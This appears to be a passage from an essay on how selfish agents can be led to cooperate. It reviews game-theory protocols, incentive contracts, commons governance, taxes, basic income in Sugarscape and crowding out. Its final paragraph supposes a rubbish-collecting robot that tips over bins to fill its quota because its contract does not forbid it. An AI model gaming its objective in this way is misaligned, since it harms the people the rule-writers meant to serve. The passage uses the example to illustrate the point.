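Row lists its favourite outcome because there is no penalty for asking. It also loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation, since it knows that a rational Column will never agree to be exploited. Neither player needs to list mutual defection, since both prefer mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists, so each player gets 3 points.

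The method works less well in the game of chicken. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 2. If both players list mutual cooperation and the two outcomes with a lone defector, the arbiter chooses one of the three at random and each player gets 3.33 points on average. But a player who expects the other to list all three does better by listing only the outcome that gives it 5. If both do this, there is no deal, so choosing what to list becomes a new dilemma. As a possible remedy, Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest letting an agent offer several outcomes as a package, which the other must accept or reject as a whole.

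A deal requires each side to be able to tell whether the other has kept it. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) considers cases where they can't. A manager agent wants a contractor agent to do a job, but is too busy to watch how hard the contractor works. The manager can still pay according to the result.

In one of Kraus's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot (the manager) hires a robot from another company (the contractor), which can work at low, medium or high effort (e = 1, 2 or 3). The contractor's utility is 17 − 10/r − 2e, where r is its pay, and it can get a utility of 10 by staying at home, so the least it will accept is 2 for low effort, 3⅓ for medium and 10 for high. The extra rubbish collected at high effort is not worth the extra pay, so the manager prefers medium effort. It offers 3⅓ if the contractor brings back the amount that medium effort produces, and nothing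 otherwise. The contractor accepts and works at medium effort without supervision.

This depends on a fixed relationship between effort and result. If the rubbish might be scattered or all in one heap, a lucky, lazy robot can bring back as much as an unlucky, hard-working one, so the manager can't infer effort from the result.

Both schemes leave enforcement to something outside the model. Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that agents are "compelled" to carry out a deal. Without this assumption, defecting is still the dominant strategy. In Kraus's scheme, the manager pays after the work is done, when a selfish manager would rather keep the money. Kraus says a manager who will need contractors again may pay to protect its reputation, but a one-time job may require outside intervention, such as making the manager's owner responsible to the contractor's owner.

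### Who enforces the rules?

Punishing others usually costs something. Suppose there is no official, and any player in the public goods game can fine a free-rider 1 unit by giving up 0.3 units itself. In a single round, no selfish player would do this. If the game continues and the fine persuades the free-rider to contribute from then on, the punisher gains 0.2 units a round and recovers its cost after two rounds. But the other eight players gain just as much without paying anything, so everyone would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. This is called second-order free-riding. (Grim players avoid the problem, because they punish by no longer contributing.)

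Letting the punisher keep the fine only partly solves the problem. Suppose an inspector can check a player at a cost of 0.3 and keep a 1-unit fine if the player has withheld. If the inspector never checked, everybody would withhold, but if it always checked, nobody would withhold and the inspector would lose money on every check. In equilibrium, it checks each player 80% of the time and each player withholds 30% of the time. Doubling the fine halves both rates but brings neither to zero. A selfish inspector also has an incentive to fine players who have done nothing wrong, so someone must monitor it.

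Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had dealt with these problems for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from irrigation canals. The farmer whose turn came next was usually waiting nearby and had a strong incentive to make sure the previous farmer stopped on time. In both places, people could serve their own interests by enforcing the rules.

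Ostrom also found that in commons that lasted, the users helped to make the rules, the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, and penalties for a first offence were usually small. These commons are strong evidence against Hobbes's view that agreements need an all-powerful ruler to enforce them, but much weaker evidence that selfish agents can manage without one. Villagers who have known each other all their lives may care about their neighbours or feel ashamed of cheating them, and small fines may be enough only because most people are willing to obey anyway. Ostrom described commons that failed too, including a fishery at Bodrum in Turkey, so users who need good rules do not always produce them.

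A group can also pay for enforcement in advance. If each of our ten players gives 0.1 units to hire a watchman, they all end with 1.9 units instead of 2, which is still far better than 1. A selfish player would rather let the others pay, so the watchman has to fine people who don't pay the fee as well as those who don't contribute. The mathematician Karl Sigmund and three colleagues compared this arrangement with individual punishment in a 2010 model where players copy those who earn more. The fund did better than individual punishers if it also punished people who had not paid into it. Otherwise, individual punishers did better. People who don't pay into a fund are visible even when everyone is contributing and there is nobody else to punish, but players keep paying for a watchman who has little to do.

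These players had no concern for others, so the model shows that selfish agents can sustain enforcement in principle. Experiments with human punishers can't easily show this, because people often find it satisfying to punish cheats.

### A sovereign chosen by vote

Hobbes's own solution was for people to hand over their power to a sovereign. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, tested a version of this with four agents that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. The agents move around a grid of 16 squares and claim the ones they cross. On its turn, an agent earns 1 point for each square it holds. It can also invade another agent's square, in which case it earns 10 points and the victim loses 25. Agents cannot die, so here a collapse of cooperation means they keep invading each other.

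Long gave some of the agents three additions based on Hobbes:

- Each agent learns from the others' experiences as if it had been in their position. Long compares this to empathy, but the agent uses the information only to estimate what it would earn itself.
- After each round of turns, the agents vote on whether to defer to a sovereign. If at least three of the four agree, all four must stay where they are and farm until the next vote.
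- When a vote succeeds, every agent receives a bonus. When it fails, those who voted for the sovereign lose 10 points.

Long ran the game three times for 250,000 steps. The agents with the additions soon learned to defer, and invasions fell to almost zero. Ordinary learners sometimes improved for a while but kept returning to invasion.

The result is less impressive than it looks. Long gave the ordinary learners the same bonus when a vote succeeded, but they could not learn from it, so unsurprisingly they didn't learn to vote for it. The thesis gives the bonus as 10 points in one place and 15 in another. Either is at least as much as an agent gets for an invasion, so the agents may have deferred for the bonus rather than for peace. Long tested the three additions only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

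The experiment also does not address who would enforce the rules, because the sovereign is part of the program. It uses no resources, has no interests of its own, and creates its bonuses from nothing. After a successful vote, the program makes invasion impossible, so the sovereign never has to punish invaders. Long suggests replacing it with a separate learning agent. This would be a much better test, since a selfish sovereign might find that it earned more by taking the farmers' land.

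The agents may also have needed little help to cooperate. When Long matched cooperative and uncooperative agents against each other, the payoffs formed a stag hunt in 10 of 15 trials. In those cases, a sovereign only has to assure the agents that the others will cooperate.

### Taxing the winners

A rule can give some of a defector's winnings to others instead of punishing the defector. In our prisoner's dilemma, suppose a 60% tax on everything a player earns above 1 point goes to the other player. Two cooperators give each other 1.2 points and still have 3 each. A player who exploits a cooperator gives 2.4 of its 5 points to the victim and keeps 2.6. Any tax rate above 50% makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

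Pinheiro and Santos (2018), in *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, an exploiter gets T and its victim gets 1 − T. With two players, a tax at rate α on payoffs above a threshold θ makes cooperation dominant if

$$\alpha > \frac{T-1}{T-\theta}.$$

If T is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5, for example, the rate has to be above 50%.

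They then simulated 1,000 agents in networks where each agent had four neighbours on average. Half the agents began as cooperators. Each agent played with all its neighbours, paid its tax, received its share of other agents' taxes, and sometimes copied a neighbour who had ended up with more. They ran 10,000 simulations for each set of conditions. Redistribution produced cooperation where defectors had otherwise taken over. It worked best in networks where a few agents had many neighbours. In those networks, every value of T they tried (up to 2) had a tax rate that led to full cooperation.

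Cooperation depended most on who received the tax money. It was common when each agent's tax went to its own neighbours. It fell drastically when the same amount went to the same number of agents chosen at random, and it also fell when the recipients included neighbours of neighbours. This is probably because a local tax compensates the cooperators whom a defector has exploited, while a random one mostly helps strangers, who may be defectors themselves.

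With the tax, populations sometimes took ten times as long to settle on one strategy. Pinheiro and Santos assume that nobody can avoid paying, and leave second-order free-riding to future research. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they suggest that rational agents would accept the tax if they had to choose a society without knowing their own place in it. But a selfish agent that already knows it is a successful defector would vote against the tax.

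### A basic income in Sugarscape

*A Little Bit Goes a Long Way* (Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman, 2025) returned to the greedy agents of Sugarscape and gave each one free sugar and spice at every step. The agents remained just as greedy and could still kill each other. Each agent needs between 1 and 4 units of each resource per step, so an income of 1 unit of each is enough only for agents with the lowest needs, while 4 units of each are enough for every agent that isn't ill. The table shows the results for 200 societies under each policy, with the same starting population and length of run as in the earlier studies.

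| Agents | Free sugar and spice per step | Died out | Survived without growing | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | None | 2 | 0 | 198 |
| Greedy | None | 69 | 0 | 131 |
| Greedy | 1 of each | 2 | 1 | 197 |
| Greedy | 2 of each | 10 | 2 | 188 |
| Greedy | 3 of each | 56 | 5 | 139 |
| Greedy | 4 of each | 78 | 9 | 113 |
| Greedy | 10 of each | 83 | 8 | 109 |

Greedy societies given the smallest income survived as often as utilitarian societies given none. They also grew larger and traded more, but their wealth was less equal and their agents scored slightly lower on happiness. Larger incomes removed most of the benefit. When agents received 10 units of each resource, about three quarters of them were ill, and they died at an average age of about 30 steps, compared with 42 when they received nothing. Milkowski and colleagues explain that the free food kept very sick agents alive long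 enough to infect their neighbours. This problem comes from Sugarscape's disease rules and has little to do with selfishness.

The researchers conclude that a moderate income is "a sufficient surrogate for global cooperation". This is a fair summary if the measure is avoiding extinction. But the income is not taken from other agents, so no agent has a reason to cheat, and the whole society gets richer. If 1,000 agents each receive 1 unit of sugar and 1 of spice, the society gains 2,000 units at every step. The study therefore shows that greedy agents do much better when food is less scarce, which Leibo and colleagues also found with their apple-gathering agents. To test whether a safety net can replace concern for others, researchers could fund the income with a tax on the agents. They could also grow the same amount of extra food on the grid, which would show whether it matters that each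 agent is guaranteed a share or only that there is more food.

*A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* (Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, repeats that a safety net can approximate the benefits of ethical behaviour, but it also proposes a method of ethical reasoning to help agents avoid wasteful conflicts.

### Agents that rewrite the game

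In the studies described so far, researchers set the rules. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2020) examines selfish agents that can change the rules themselves, and so might rig them. It uses all 144 games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The players start with a random game. The player who does better in it chooses every later game, but can make only small changes each time, such as swapping one player's best and second-best outcomes. That player looks for a game with a single, predictable equilibrium that gives it its favourite outcome, regardless of what the other player gets.

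The process can end in any of 54 games. Of these, 27 (50%) are what Frey and Atkisson call win–win games, in which both players like the same outcome best. Only 25% of all 144 games are win–win, so purely selfish choices double the share.

A short calculation explains the figure. In equilibrium, the powerful player gets its favourite outcome and the weaker player makes its best reply, which means choosing the better of two outcomes. Half the time, those two include the weaker player's favourite of all four, and then both players get what they want most. The weaker player therefore does well because it is free to choose its reply.

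That freedom helps less in larger groups. With three players there are eight outcomes, and each of the two weaker players still chooses between only two, so the chance that both get their favourite falls to 1 in 16. Frey and Atkisson found that the process barely changed equality in larger groups, where the final games suited only the player in charge. In their model, a player also gives up nothing by changing the rules, and the loser can't object or leave. The result gives some reason to hope that two selfish agents will agree on fair rules, but almost no reason to expect the same of a large society with one ruler.

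### Can incentives drive out concern for others?

If the members of a society are partly unselfish, rules designed for selfish agents could make them behave worse. Economists call this crowding out. In the best-known experiment, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents about three dollars for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Lateness did not rise in the same way at the four centres that never introduced a fine.

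One explanation is that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the teachers, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Natalie Gold (2020) suggests more generally, in an abstract listed on ScienceGate's *selfish agents* page, that our motives depend on how we frame a situation, and that a payment can replace the frame that made us want to help.

The experiment can't confirm this, because Gneezy and Rustichini measured when parents arrived but not why. A selfish parent might have worried that the centre would expel a child for repeated lateness, then learned from the small fine that nothing so serious would happen. Such a parent would also have kept arriving late after the fine ended. The study covered only ten centres in one city and tested only one small fine. A fine of a hundred dollars would probably have made nearly everyone punctual.

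The size of the fine matters in our public goods game too. Suppose six of the ten players contribute out of commitment and the other four are selfish and don't, so the group has 16 units. A fine of 0.5 is too small to deter the selfish players. If it also leads the other six to treat withholding as something they can pay for, nobody contributes and the group has only 10 units, before any fines. A fine of 1 makes all ten contribute, whatever their motives. Crowding out is therefore most harmful when a penalty is too weak to deter selfish players, or when the group later removes it.

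It also requires agents whose concern for others can change. If an agent puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs, a fine adds to that concern and can't reduce it. A player that values each other player's unit at a fifth of its own contributes when the fine is above 0.44, while a selfish player contributes only when it is above 0.8. Language-model agents are harder to predict because they respond to the wording of a prompt, so a sentence about fines might change their behaviour more than the fine itself would justify. One could test this by introducing a fine too small to matter and seeing whether they contribute less.

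### Cooperation or compliance?

Our definition of a cooperative society does not mention motives, so a society that relies on fines qualifies as long as the fines work. Many people would call its members compliant rather than cooperative. The difference affects what happens if enforcement stops. If the watchman in our public goods game falls asleep for one round and all the players know it, those who contribute only to avoid the fine will withhold their units, while those who contribute out of commitment will still contribute.

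Agents in some of the simulated societies do not even choose to comply with a rule. The greedy agents in Sugarscape follow no rule when they receive a basic income, and Long's agents cannot break the sovereign's rule once they have voted for it. Pinheiro and Santos's agents do choose to cooperate, but only because the tax makes it profitable.

For some purposes, compliance is enough. A fishery recovers equally well whether the crews respect the quota out of fear or out of concern for each other. Motives matter more when the people who write the rules have overlooked something. Kraus's contractor is paid to bring back a certain amount of rubbish. If tipping over the city's bins were a faster way to fill its quota, a robot that cared only about its pay would do it, because the contract doesn't forbid it. A robot that also cared about having clean streets would leave the bins alone.
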